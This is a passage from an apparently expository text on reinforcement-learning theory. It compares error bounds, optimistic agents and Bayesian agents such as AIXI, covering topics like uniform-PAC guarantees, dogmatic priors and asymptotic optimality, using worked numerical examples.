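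In environments where nothing is fatal, the measure can reveal failures that average reward alone does not explain. Elelimy and colleagues trained a standard algorithm, PPO, to control a simulated swimmer for 50 million steps without ever resetting it. In all ten runs, the agent improved for a while and then lost the ability to learn by about step 20 million. The researchers used copies of each agent's network, saved at different points in training, as deviations. Starting from histories where the agent was failing, the best saved copy almost always earned more than the agent did. A better policy was therefore still available, and the agent could have represented it.

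## Meeting the bound with poor choices: needless exploration, large errors and short horizons

An agent can satisfy an error bound and still get much less reward than it could, even in an environment where it can undo everything it does. For example, it may give up reward to run tests that cannot change its plans, or lose a little reward at every step.

### Testing an option that cannot be the best

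Suppose an agent can use either of two machines at every step. It doesn't know exactly what each machine pays on average, but it knows that the first pays between 0 and 0.3 per step and the second between 0.7 and 0.8. The highest possible average for the first machine is below the lowest for the second, so the agent has no reason to use the first. Sunehag and Hutter use these intervals to argue that blindly minimizing errors is a mistake even where the agent can always recover.

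A rule that always tests the option on which the hypotheses disagree most would nevertheless pick the first machine, because its interval is three times as wide. If the machine pays 1 or 0 at random, finding out whether it pays 15% or 16% of the time takes roughly 10,000 pulls. Each pull earns at least 0.54 less on average than a pull of the second machine, so the agent gives up more than 5,000 units of reward to learn something that doesn't affect what it should do next. All these pulls may count as errors, but a bound for stochastic environments can easily allow that many. MERL's bound allowed about 4 × 10¹⁵ errors in the earlier example with ten hypotheses.

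An optimistic agent never plays the first machine, because every hypothesis predicts at most 0.3 from it and at least 0.7 from the second. The agent tests whether an option is as good as the most favorable hypothesis predicts, but it doesn't try to find out whether a bad option is very bad.

Sunehag and Hutter say that MERL explores in the wasteful way because it looks for the largest difference in predicted value. But the pseudocode that Lattimore and colleagues published compares only policies that are optimal under at least one surviving hypothesis. This excludes using the first machine, which is optimal under none.

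MERL can still waste reward if the intervals overlap slightly. Suppose the first machine might pay anything from 0 to 0.75, and one hypothesis predicts 0.75 for the first machine and 0.7 for the second. The first machine is optimal under that hypothesis, and MERL tests it first because the predictions for it differ by 0.75, while those for the second machine differ by only 0.1. An optimist would start with the second machine and, if it paid 0.8, would never need to try the first.

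### Requiring rational choices first

Sunehag and Hutter respond by first restricting attention to agents that choose rationally, and only then asking which of these agents make few errors. They define rationality in terms of bets. A bet on an event with m possible outcomes is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₘ), and an agent that takes the bet receives xᵢ if outcome i occurs (or pays, if xᵢ is negative). Their strict axioms are:

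1. Every bet is acceptable to the agent, rejectable, or both.
2. A bet x is acceptable exactly when −x, the other side of the same bet, is rejectable.
3. If x and y are acceptable, so is λx + κy for any positive numbers λ and κ.
4. The agent accepts, and does not reject, any bet that makes a profit whatever happens.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown from nearly the same axioms that such an agent acts as if it had a single probability distribution over the outcomes. There are unique probabilities p₁, …, pₘ such that the agent accepts x if

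p₁x₁ + … + pₘxₘ > 0

and rejects it if the sum is negative.

The proof is geometric. By axiom 3, the acceptable bets form a cone in the space of all bets. The rejectable bets form its mirror image by axiom 2, and the two cones together fill the space by axiom 1. Axiom 4 rules out the case where each cone is the whole space, so a flat surface through the origin must separate them. The direction perpendicular to this surface gives the probabilities.

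We can infer the probability *p* that an agent assigns to a machine paying from whether it accepts a bet that wins *a* if the machine pays and loses 1 if it does not. If the agent rejects the bet whenever *a* is below 1.5 and accepts it whenever *a* is above 1.5, then 1.5*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 0.4.

To apply this to an agent that acts repeatedly, Sunehag and Hutter treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision. Each outcome is a history that might result, and its payout is the discounted reward in that history. A strictly rational agent therefore starts with a single belief about the environment, updates it by Bayes' rule, and maximizes expected discounted reward under it.

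The argument requires the agent to have an opinion on every conceivable bet. Sunehag and Hutter conceded in 2011 that a decision maker with only one task may not need probabilities. To choose between two equally good pizza companies, it need only believe that one is more likely to deliver on time.

The strict axioms also exclude the optimistic agent, which has no single belief. Sunehag and Hutter therefore propose a weaker set:

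1. The agent either accepts or rejects every bet, never both.
2. If it rejects x, it does not reject −x.
3. If it rejects x and y, it also rejects λx + κy for any positive λ and κ.
4. It rejects any bet that makes a loss whatever happens.

The agent may now accept both sides of a bet. These axioms yield a set of distributions instead of a single one, and the agent accepts a bet if its expected payout is positive under at least one distribution in the set. When it has several options, it can compare the highest expected payout each one has under any distribution in the set, and take the option for which this is largest. If the set consists of the surviving hypotheses, this is the optimistic rule.

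The weaker axioms allow the agent to accept a combination of bets that is certain to lose. Suppose the chance that a machine pays is 0.4 under one of the agent's distributions and 0.6 under another. The agent accepts a bet that wins 1 if the machine pays and loses 1.2 otherwise, because the expected payout is 0.12 when the chance is 0.6. It also accepts a bet that wins 1 if the machine fails to pay and loses 1.2 otherwise, because the expected payout is 0.12 when the chance is 0.4. If it takes both bets, it loses 0.2 whatever happens.

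Sunehag and Hutter reply that an agent acting in sequence takes bets one at a time. It may also have to accept a bet to learn its outcome, and what it learns early can raise its later earnings.

Both sets of axioms rule out the first machine, because choosing it over the second loses at least 0.4 under every hypothesis. They also rule out pulling the lever that ends all reward when every hypothesis predicts this effect, which neither an error count nor deviation regret could do.

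The two sets can differ if a third machine pays between 0.2 and 0.85. If every value in each interval is equally likely, the third machine pays 0.525 on average and the second pays 0.75. A strictly rational agent that considers only the next payout therefore chooses the second machine. The optimist chooses the third because its highest possible payout is 0.85, compared with 0.8 for the second.

This choice can make sense for an agent that will face the same machines many times. A trial loses at most 0.6 per step while it lasts, and a machine that yields 0.85 would give at least 0.05 more on every later step. A strictly rational agent that could plan over its whole life would weigh that loss against the possible gain, and might try the third machine too. It might also read the sign beside the doors, which the optimist ignores. Sunehag and Hutter intend the weaker axioms for agents that cannot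 plan that far ahead.

### A gamble that the weaker axioms allow

Now suppose the agent has a machine that is certain to give a reward of 0.8 per step, and a button that it can press once. Pressing the button gives 0.81 at every step from then on under one hypothesis, and 0 forever under the other. With γ = 0.9, the machine has a value of 8, and pressing the button has a value of 8.1 under the first hypothesis. The optimistic agent therefore presses the button, just as it pulled the lever when one hypothesis predicted a higher value for it.

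If the good hypothesis is true, the agent gains 10 units of reward per thousand steps by pressing. If it is false, the agent loses 800. A strictly rational agent would press only if it gave the good hypothesis a probability above 80/81, or about 98.8%. The optimist ignores probabilities here, so it would press even if the good hypothesis had a one in a million chance of being true, as long as it was on the optimist's list.

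If the gamble fails, the agent has again made only one ε-error. It has also satisfied the weaker axioms, because pressing the button was not certain to lose. Sunehag and Hutter admit that a demand for rational action does not prevent disaster, "since nothing can". That is true of heaven and hell, but here the agent could have had 0.8 at every step by leaving the button alone. (Sunehag and Hutter also suggest letting a pessimistic filter remove dangerous actions before the optimist chooses.)

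The weaker axioms do not require the agent to press either. An agent with a single distribution satisfies them if it accepts all break-even bets, and it can still decline to press if it gives the good hypothesis a low enough probability. The optimist presses because it treats each surviving hypothesis, however improbable, as a separate distribution. The axioms exclude only choices that are certain to lose, so how reckless the agent is depends on which distributions it considers.

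### Losses too small to count

As an earlier example showed, losses too small to count as errors can add up. If one machine gives a reward of 0.8 per step and an agent always uses another that gives 0.795, the agent's value gap is 0.05 for γ = 0.9. This gap is below ε if ε = 0.1, so the agent loses 5,000 units of reward in a million steps without making an error, although it could switch machines at any time.

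*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) points out that many algorithms with PAC bounds are designed to stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best.

Regret includes these small losses, but a hundred losses of 0.01 add as much to it as one loss of 1. Dann and colleagues note that in medicine, rare severe complications and frequent minor side effects are different problems, even if they add up to the same total.

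### Counting errors at every tolerance

Dann and colleagues propose a bound that limits the number of errors of every size at once. They study Markov decision processes that the agent plays in episodes of fixed length, with a fresh start after each one. An episode counts as an ε-error if the agent's policy has an expected total reward more than ε below the best. Let N(ε) be the number of such episodes. An algorithm is **uniform-PAC** if

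P( N(ε) ≤ F(1/ε, log(1/δ)) for all ε > 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where F is a polynomial that may also depend on the size of the problem. An ordinary PAC bound makes this promise only for one value of ε.

An agent that stays 0.05 below the best forever fails this test, because it makes infinitely many errors for ε = 0.04. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a uniform-PAC agent and the best must tend to zero.

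The uniform bound also gives a much lower limit on total loss. Suppose that no gap exceeds 1 and that the bound is 1/ε², leaving out constants. An ordinary PAC bound with ε = 0.01 allows a gap of up to 1 in 10,000 episodes and up to 0.01 in all the others, so the total loss over a million episodes can reach about 20,000 units of reward. Under the uniform bound, at most 100 episodes can have a gap above 0.1, at most 10,000 can have a gap above 0.01, and so on for every other size. The total loss is then at most about 2,000 units. More generally, Dann and colleagues show that the limit from the ordinary PAC bound grows as T^(2/3) over T episodes, while the limit from the uniform bound grows only as √T, apart from logarithms.

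Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent for deterministic environments already has a bound of this kind. Its algorithm does not use ε, so the earlier bound on L(ε) holds for every ε in the same run. The sum of all the agent's gaps equals the area under L(ε), so

sum of all gaps = ∫ L(ε) dε ≤ (N−1)/(1−γ)²,

where N is the number of hypotheses and the integral runs from 0 to 1/(1−γ). For ten hypotheses and γ = 0.9, the sum is at most 900.

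In the environment with ten doors and no lever, this limits regret to 0.1 × 900 + 18 = 108 by the earlier formula for total reward, however long the agent runs. The bound for ε = 0.1 alone gave a limit of 442 after a thousand steps, and that limit grew with every further step.

Stochastic environments require a different algorithm. Optimistic agents usually keep a range of plausible values for each action, and many make its width proportional to √(log T / n), where T is the current time step and n is the number of times they have tried the action. When they stop taking an action, its range slowly widens as T grows until the action looks attractive again, so they return to every bad action infinitely often. Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV, instead uses widths proportional to about √(log log n / n), which do not grow while the agent is not taking an action.

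Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee both a finite PAC bound for small ε and expected regret that grows more slowly than time in every problem with two random machines. To keep its errors finite, the agent must at some point permanently stop using a machine that looks worse. There is always some chance that this machine is the better one and its results were unlucky. If the agent abandons the better machine in 5% of runs and then loses 0.1 per step, the average loss over a million steps is 5,000. The √T limit for uniform-PAC algorithms holds only with probability 1 − δ and does not limit the loss in the remaining runs.

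### Errors still to come

As with Littlestone's mistake bound, none of these counts determines when the errors occur. If the bound for a question-answering program allows 1,000 more wrong answers, the next 1,000 answers could all be wrong. Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers would not help, because the bound allows the same mistake every time.

The bound does guarantee a low error rate over a long enough series. At most 0.1% of the next million answers can be wrong. This is enough if a wrong answer does little harm, but not if a single one could be disastrous.

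Testing may not use up the errors that the bound allows. A program that has seen only easy questions may have made none of them, so a long record without mistakes does not show that few are left.

The list of surviving hypotheses is more informative about the deterministic optimist's future errors than the number of past errors is. The proof of its bound applies from any point in the run if we count only the surviving hypotheses. If three remain, the agent can make at most 2 × 46 = 92 more errors at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, regardless of how many it has already made. Those errors could still come at any time, and each could be as large as the best achievable value.

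Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, object that even a uniform-PAC algorithm may choose a very bad policy in some late round. In a clinical trial, for instance, later patients should receive better treatments than earlier ones. Their **uniform last-iterate guarantee** requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap in round t ≤ F(δ, t) for every t,

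where F is typically a power of 1/t multiplied by logarithms. They prove that such a guarantee with a falling limit implies a uniform-PAC bound, and that F cannot in general fall faster than about 1/√t.

Elimination algorithms achieve this rate when there are finitely many options. They try the remaining options in turn and permanently drop any option that is, with high confidence, worse than another. If such an algorithm started with the two intervals, it would drop the machine that pays at most 0.3 without ever using it.

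Optimistic algorithms do worse by this standard. They avoid some pointless tests but can postpone useful ones for a long time. The common ones that return to bad options infinitely often cannot have a falling limit on their gap. A refined version, lil'UCB, chooses bad options only finitely often, but Liu and colleagues construct problems with two options where its gap is still at least of the order of t^(−1/4) in some late round. At round one million, t^(−1/4) is about 0.03 and 1/√t is 0.001, leaving out constants and logarithms.

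In general environments, no limit on the gap at step t can depend only on t and the number of hypotheses and still fall as t grows. An environment might give the agent nothing to learn from for a million steps and then present the ten doors. Whichever door the agent opens first is wrong under nine of the ten hypotheses. Liu and colleagues can give a limit that depends on the round number because their agents start the same problem again each round.

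### A horizon that is too short

An error bound measures value with the agent's own discount factor, which may give little weight to most of the reward that the designer cares about. Suppose an agent must choose once between consuming and saving. Consuming pays 0.6 at the first step and 0.1 at every later step, while saving pays 0.5 at every step. The values are

consuming: 0.6 + 0.1γ/(1−γ)

saving: 0.5/(1−γ).

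Consuming has the higher value when 0.1 > 0.4γ/(1−γ), which means γ < 0.2. An agent with γ < 0.2 therefore consumes and makes no error for any ε. Over 1,000 steps, it earns 0.6 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.5, whereas saving would have earned 500. With ε = 0.1, consuming does not count as an error for any γ up to 1/3, because its value is at most 0.1 below the value of saving.

The same thing can happen when the choice is reversible. Suppose that consuming pays 0.6 now and 0.1 at the next step, and then the agent has the same choice again. Saving still pays 0.5 per step. Consuming has the higher discounted return for any γ below 0.25, so an agent with γ = 0.2 consumes whenever it can. It makes no errors, but it earns 350 in 1,000 steps, while saving would earn 500.

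For γ = 0, the worse agent makes fewer errors. Saving has a value of 0.5 and consuming a value of 0.6, so for ε = 0.05 an agent that always saves makes an error at every step, even though it has a higher income than one that always consumes. Sunehag and Hutter prove their error bound for optimistic agents in stochastic environments only for γ = 0.

A longer horizon reduces the problem but does not remove it. With γ = 0.99, an agent will accept an extra 0.1 reward now in exchange for losing 0.001 at every later step, because that loss is worth only 0.099 after discounting. Over a million steps, the undiscounted loss totals about 1,000 units.

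Because error bounds grow with the horizon, a designer who picked the agent with the smallest bound would pick the most short-sighted one.

Designers often choose a short horizon because planning further ahead takes too much computation. Sunehag and Hutter's example is MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that chooses its actions by simulating possible futures. A discount factor of 0.99999 gives an effective horizon of 100,000 steps, but simulating that many steps for every possible plan at every decision is infeasible. The program simulates only to the end of the current episode, such as one game of PacMan, even if it will play a thousand games.

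If the program already knows how the game works, maximizing the score of each game separately is the right approach. If it doesn't, this approach may lead it to keep using a poor strategy, because the benefit of trying something new would come mostly in later games. Optimism helps because it gives the program a reason to try a strategy in the current game if that strategy might score highly.

Optimism does not help the agent choose between consuming and saving, because the agent already knows the reward for each choice. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge in their conclusion that "highly undesirable strategies" can sometimes satisfy guarantees for a short horizon, and they give this as a reason for requiring rationality first. But their axioms judge choices by discounted reward. When γ is below 0.2, saving in the original example is a certain loss by that measure, so both sets of axioms require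 the agent to consume.

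## The Bayesian agent that stops exploring

An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by making infinitely many errors even though every choice is correct by its own beliefs. One example is the strictly rational agent, which maximizes expected value under a single belief that it updates by Bayes' rule. This agent has no finite-error bound, even if it has only two hypotheses and can undo everything it does.

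### Declining a trial

Suppose a safe machine pays 0.5 per step. A new machine pays 1 at every step under one hypothesis and 0 at every step under the other, and the agent can return to the safe machine whenever it likes. With γ = 0.9, the safe machine has a value of 5. A single trial of the new machine shows which hypothesis is true. If the new machine is good, the agent keeps using it and gets a value of 10. If it is bad, the agent loses one step and goes back, which is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. An agent that gives the good hypothesis probability p therefore values the trial at

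10p + 4.5(1−p) = 4.5 + 5.5p.

This is more than 5 only if p exceeds 1/11, or about 0.091. At p = 0.05 the trial is worth 4.775, so the agent uses the safe machine. That machine pays 0.5 under both hypotheses, so its payouts give no evidence about the new one. The probability therefore stays at 0.05, and the agent makes the same choice at every later step.

If the new machine is good, the best value is 10 at every step and the agent's value is 5, so every step is an ε-error for any ε below 5. The optimist instead tries the new machine at once because one hypothesis predicts a value of 10. It makes at most one error, and only if the machine is bad.

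An agent that looks further ahead is more willing to try the new machine. For a general discount factor γ, it tries the machine if p is above (1−γ)/(2−γ), which is about 0.01 for γ = 0.99 and 0.001 for γ = 0.999. With p = 0.05, the agent tries the new machine if its effective horizon is longer than 19 steps. But for any fixed γ, a low enough p keeps the agent at the safe machine.

### Accurate predictions about the path taken

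The agent in this example predicts its own rewards perfectly. It expects 0.5 per step and gets 0.5 per step.

Something similar holds for Bayesian agents in general. They predict with a weighted average of their hypotheses, the mixture ξ. If the true environment has a weight of 0.05, then ξ gives every event at least 0.05 times its true probability. This is enough for the merging theorem, so the mixture's predictions approach the truth along the history that the agent produces. With probability 1,

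V(π, hₜ; ξ) − V(π, hₜ) → 0,

where π is the agent's own policy. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, calls this on-policy value convergence.

The result does not cover policies that the agent doesn't follow. In the example, the agent values trying the new machine at 4.775 when the true value is 10, and playing the safe machine never corrects this estimate. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that convergence of predictions is not sufficient for convergence of behavior. An agent needs good predictions about two actions to choose well between them, but it may be collecting data on only one.

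An optimistic agent is always drawn to a true hypothesis that predicts more reward than its current plan. In a Bayesian agent, that hypothesis influences the choice only in proportion to its weight, and here the other hypothesis has 95% of the weight.

### AIXI

The best-known Bayesian agent of this type is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. Its hypotheses include all computable environments, and it gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but its truth-in-class assumption is very weak, requiring only that some program could generate its environment.

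According to Lattimore and Hutter, Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in this class, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the conjecture as being about strong asymptotic optimality. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, meaning fixed initial weights, is even weakly asymptotically optimal there. This refutes both versions, since strong asymptotic optimality implies weak.

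The key idea of Orseau's proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter found this somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows with a small example how an agent that explores at first can later stop. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 before some step i and 1 from step i on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that this second action always gives 0, and probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2, ...

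With γ = 0.9, the agent has good reason to try the second action at step 0. With probability 1/4 the action already pays, so a single trial has an expected value of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4.5 = 5.875, compared with 5 for the safe action. But suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will ever pay is now only 1/103, and any further trial is worth at most

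(102/103) × 4.5 + (1/103) × 10 ≈ 4.55.

So the agent never tries the action again. It actually stops trying much earlier than step 100. After a failed trial at step n, the probability that the action will ever give a reward is 1/(n+3), and the agent tries again only if this probability is above 1/11, as with the two machines. It therefore stops after its first failure at step 8 or later. If the action starts to give a reward at step 1,000, the agent never finds out, and from then on its value is 5 below the best value at every step.

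The same reasoning applies to AIXI once it has stopped exploring in some environment. We can change that environment so that an action the agent no longer takes would give a high reward. The agent sees the same history as before, so it behaves the same way, even though a much better option is available. The changed environment is also computable, so it was already among AIXI's hypotheses with a positive weight, but that weight is too small to make trying the action worthwhile.

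### Priors that lock the agent into a policy

How much a Bayesian agent explores depends on its prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take nearly any behavior one could program and construct a prior that makes AIXI stick to it.

A dogmatic prior can be built from any computable policy π and any of AIXI's usual mixtures ξ. The construction uses an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The new prior combines ν and ξ, giving ν a hundred times the weight of ξ.

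While the agent follows π, the two parts of this prior make identical predictions, so their weights stay at 100/101 and 1/101 whatever the agent observes. With γ = 0.9, deviating from π has value 0 under ν and at most 10 under ξ, so its value under the whole prior is at most 10/101 ≈ 0.099. Following π has the same value under the whole prior as under ξ. Whenever that value is above 0.1, which is 1% of the maximum of 10, the only optimal action is the one that π prescribes.

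Suppose π is to keep using a machine that gives a reward of 0.02 per step, while a machine next to it gives 1. Staying at the first machine has a value of 0.2, which is above 0.1, so the agent stays there forever. The agent believes that leaving would end all reward, and because it never leaves, it never learns that this is false.

Leike and Hutter also consider an agent that earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit in a sequence. If π gets only every third bit right, a dogmatic prior limits AIXI to an average reward of 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this, since it loses nothing by deviating when π is about to predict wrongly.

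Leike and Hutter acknowledge that a dogmatic prior is unnatural, but they point out that there is no accepted definition of a natural one. AIXI's prior depends on the programming language (formally, the universal Turing machine) used to measure program length. A dogmatic prior corresponds to an odd choice of language, but by the usual measure not a very odd one, because translating a program from the ordinary language into the dogmatic one adds only about 7 bits for the numbers above.

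Seven bits hardly matter for pure prediction. Solomonoff's method uses the same kind of prior to predict sequences, and the number of errors it makes is at most proportional to the length of the shortest program for the sequence. Changing the language therefore adds only a constant to the bound. For an acting agent, the same change can turn a finite number of ε-errors into an infinite number, and Leike and Hutter conclude that no similar invariance theorem can hold for AIXI.

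Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments, so it does not distinguish AIXI from other policies. If a rival does better than a policy π in one environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Another environment in the class reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever after π's action and 0 forever after any other. The rival does worse there, so it does not do at least as well as π in every environment.

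Bayesian agents do converge in some narrower classes of environments. Leike and Hutter cite Hutter's result that the Bayesian agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for ergodic Markov decision processes if its effective horizon grows without limit. This class contains no environment in which a deviation ends all reward, so the agent assigns no probability to one. The growing horizon also eventually makes any trial worthwhile, just as the threshold in the two-machine example falls to zero as γ approaches 1.

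### Optimistic priors

Sunehag and Hutter give more general conditions under which a Bayesian agent converges. Their Theorem 19 requires two things of the mixture ξ:

- **Domination:** for some constant c > 0, ξ gives every history at least c times its true probability.
- **Optimism:** with probability 1, there is a time after which V∗(hₜ; ξ) ≥ V∗(hₜ), where V∗(hₜ; ξ) is the best value that any policy has under ξ.

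Then, with probability 1, the agent's value eventually stays within any given ε of the best value. The proof takes one line. For all large enough t,

V(π, hₜ) ≥ V(π, hₜ; ξ) − ε = V∗(hₜ; ξ) − ε ≥ V∗(hₜ) − ε.

The first step holds because domination makes the predictions for the agent's own policy accurate. The equality holds because the agent follows the best policy under ξ, and the last step is the optimism condition. Like the other proofs that use the merging theorem, this one gives no error count.

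In the two-machine example, suppose the new machine is good. At p = 0.05, the best value under ξ is 5 and the true best value is 10. The agent never tries the new machine, so p stays at 0.05 and the optimism condition fails forever. At p = 0.2, the best value under ξ is 5.6, still below 10, but the agent tries the new machine, p rises to 1, and the condition holds from the next step on. A prior can therefore satisfy the theorem without being optimistic from the start, if it is favorable enough to make the agent try the new machine.

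Domination is easy to achieve, because any mixture that gives the true environment a positive weight dominates it. Sunehag and Hutter call the optimism condition restrictive. AIXI's mixture dominates every computable environment, so Orseau's result implies that AIXI fails the optimism condition for at least one of them, whatever weights the mixture uses.

Sunehag and Hutter illustrate the theorem with a line of six states, s₁ to s₆. The agent starts in s₁ and can move left or right. It gets 0 in s₁ and −1 in each of s₂ to s₅. In environment ν₁ it gets +1 in s₆, and in ν₂ it gets −1 there. (Their discussion at one point has exploring pay off in ν₂, but by their own definition the +1 is in ν₁.)

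With γ = 0.9, walking to s₆ and staying there has a value of about 3.12 in ν₁. In ν₂, the agent receives a reward of −1 at s₆ and walks back, which has a value of about −6.13. If both environments have equal weight, the walk has an expected value of about −1.50, while staying in s₁ is worth 0. The Bayesian agent therefore stays in s₁, and if ν₁ is the true environment, its value is about 3.12 below the best value at every step. Giving more weight to simpler environments does not help, because ν₁ is no simpler than ν₂.

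If we add a third environment, ν₃, in which s₆ gives a very high reward of 10, and give all three environments equal weight, the expected value of the walk rises to about 19.7. The agent then goes to s₆, sees the reward there and acts optimally afterwards, whether ν₁ or ν₂ is true. The added hypothesis makes the agent explore even if it is false and the designer has no reason to believe it. But in ν₂ the agent loses 6.13 on a walk that it would have declined under the original weights.

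Theorem 21 relaxes the optimism condition by giving the agent a finite set of priors instead of one. The agent follows the policy with the highest value under any prior in the set. Every prior must dominate the truth, but after some point only one has to be optimistic at any given time, and which one can change. The agent doesn't need to delete any priors, because domination ensures that their predictions about the path it takes all converge to the truth.

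For instance, with the two machines, the agent might have one prior with p = 0.05 and another with p = 0.2. The trial has a value of 5.6 under the second prior, so the agent tries the new machine. After one step, both priors lead to the same correct answer.

For AIXI, Sunehag and Hutter suggest picking several programming languages that seem natural and using the prior from each. They say this reduces the problem of choosing a language but does not fully solve it. Using several priors can also lead an agent to deviate from the policy that a dogmatic prior prescribes, if a more open-minded prior gives some deviation a higher value than the dogmatic prior gives that policy. However, the dogmatic prior may be right, in which case deviating ends all reward.

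### Whether the missing bound is a defect

Sunehag and Hutter treat the Bayesian agent's dependence on its prior as a weakness. Its policy is by definition the best one under the prior, but may be much worse in the true environment. Regarding AIXI as "optimal by construction", a possibility *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* mentions, would guarantee little. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some dogmatic prior brings AIXI's value arbitrarily close to that policy's in every environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* compares eight notions of optimality and finds that only asymptotic optimality, which AIXI lacks, is both objective and nontrivial in general environments.

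Cohen and colleagues take a more favorable view, writing that AIXI may decide at some point that more exploration is not worth the risk, and that this "seems like reasonable behavior". One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. If he could have flown, he was making an error every day by the standard of asymptotic optimality.

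In the two-machine example, the favorable view is right if the probability of 0.05 is well founded and the agent's discount factor reflects what the designer wants. Suppose there are 100 separate cases, and the new machine is good in five of them. The Bayesian agent gets a total discounted value of 500, and the optimist gets 5 × 10 + 95 × 4.5 = 477.5. In the 95 cases where the new machine is not good, the optimist makes an error and the Bayesian agent makes none. The Bayesian agent has no finite-error bound only because such a bound must hold for every environment on the list, however improbable, and its errors never end in the five cases where the new machine is good.

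The discount factor matters as much as the probability. Over 1,000 steps without discounting, the Bayesian agent earns 500 units of reward in each case, and the optimist earns about 524 on average. Declining the trial is correct for an agent that plans about ten steps ahead, but a mistake for a designer who intends to run the agent for a thousand. Here the endless errors do reflect a real loss, which a longer horizon would remove.

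The button from the earlier gamble differs from the new machine because the agent cannot go back after pressing it. Whatever the discount factor, a Bayesian agent should press it only if the good hypothesis has a probability above 80/81. An agent that gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.05 and declines makes an ε-error at every step if the hypothesis is true (for γ = 0.9 and any ε below 0.1), just like the agent that never tries the new machine. Unlike that agent, it would have no reason to change its decision if it looked further ahead.

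## Convergence in every computable environment, and its price

A designer who doesn't know which hypotheses to list could include every environment a computer program can generate. That list is infinite, so no finite-error bound holds for it. An agent can still approach optimal behavior in the long run, but only by continuing to try things that may destroy it.

### What no deterministic policy can achieve

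Lattimore and Hutter considered the class of all deterministic computable environments, and policies that prescribe one definite action after every history. Their Theorem 8 has three parts:

1. If the discount function is computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
2. No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.
3. For some discount functions, no policy at all is weakly asymptotically optimal.

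The proof of part 1 starts with an agent that does well in one environment and constructs another that looks the same to the agent but where it does badly. In the first environment, going up gives a reward of 0.5 and going down gives 0. With γ = 0.9, always going up has a value of 5. Going down three times in a row loses 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) ≈ 1.36, measured from the start of the run. If the agent did this infinitely often, its gap would return to 1.36 infinitely often. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore stop going down three times in a row after some step T.

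The second environment is identical until step T. After that, the third down in a row gives a reward of 1, and so does every later down. The agent never goes down three times in a row after T, so it gets the same rewards as before, acts the same way and has a value of at most 5. If it went down at every step, it would get nothing for two steps and 1 per step after that, worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The agent's value is at least 3.1 below the optimal value at every step after T, so it is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

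Three steps are enough here because they carry 27% of the total weight. For other discount functions, the run has to cover just over a quarter of the remaining weight. The discount function must be computable so that a program can compute the run's length and generate the second environment.

One environment is enough for part 2. It gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does something other than what its policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. If the policy is computable, so is this environment. The best value is 10 at every step, and the agent's value is 0.

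Lattimore and Hutter do not think this rules out building general agents. The environment in part 2 is about as complex as the policy and works specifically against it. They think such environments are uncommon, unless the environment is itself a learning agent. They also note that smaller classes of environments, such as finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards, avoid the problem.

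The discount function in part 3 weights the reward at step k by 1/(k(k+1)). At step t, half of the remaining weight lies in the next t steps, so an agent at step one million looks about a million steps ahead. Going up again gives 0.5, but going down now gives 0.25. The reward of 1 becomes available only after the agent has kept going down from some step t to step 2t.

However large t is, an agent that makes a run like this spends a quarter of its first 2t steps with a value at least 1/16 below the best (on a scale from 0 to 1), which lowers its average value over those steps by at least 1/64. It can't do this infinitely often and remain weakly asymptotically optimal. If it stops making such runs, there is an environment in which another run would have unlocked the higher reward, and in that environment its value stays at least 1/8 below the best forever.

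### Exploring in random bursts

With geometric discounting, the effective horizon stays the same, so exploration can take up a shrinking share of the agent's time. Lattimore and Hutter use this to construct a weakly asymptotically optimal agent. It lists all deterministic computable environments in some order and normally follows the best policy for the first one that fits its experience. At step i, it starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/i, tossing a coin to choose between its two actions for about log i steps.

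The first environment that fits can change only finitely often, because the agent moves down the list and can never pass the true environment. Suppose the agent settles on a false environment whose best policy is seriously worse than the truly best policy on a lasting share of all steps. Then infinitely many bursts start at such steps. Eventually, the coin tosses in one of these bursts match the truly best policy for long enough to reveal the difference. This refutes the false environment, so the agent cannot have settled on it.

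This agent spends only about a hundred of its first million steps exploring, but it learns extremely slowly. If checking an option takes 44 steps, enough to cover 99% of the discount weight at γ = 0.9, the bursts of exploration are too short until about step 10¹⁹. Even then, fewer than one in ten trillion bursts would follow the right path by chance. The theorem guarantees convergence in the limit, but it gives no guarantee for any number of steps that an actual agent could take.

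No computer can run the agent either, because there is no general procedure for finding the first environment that fits.

### Why Thompson sampling converges

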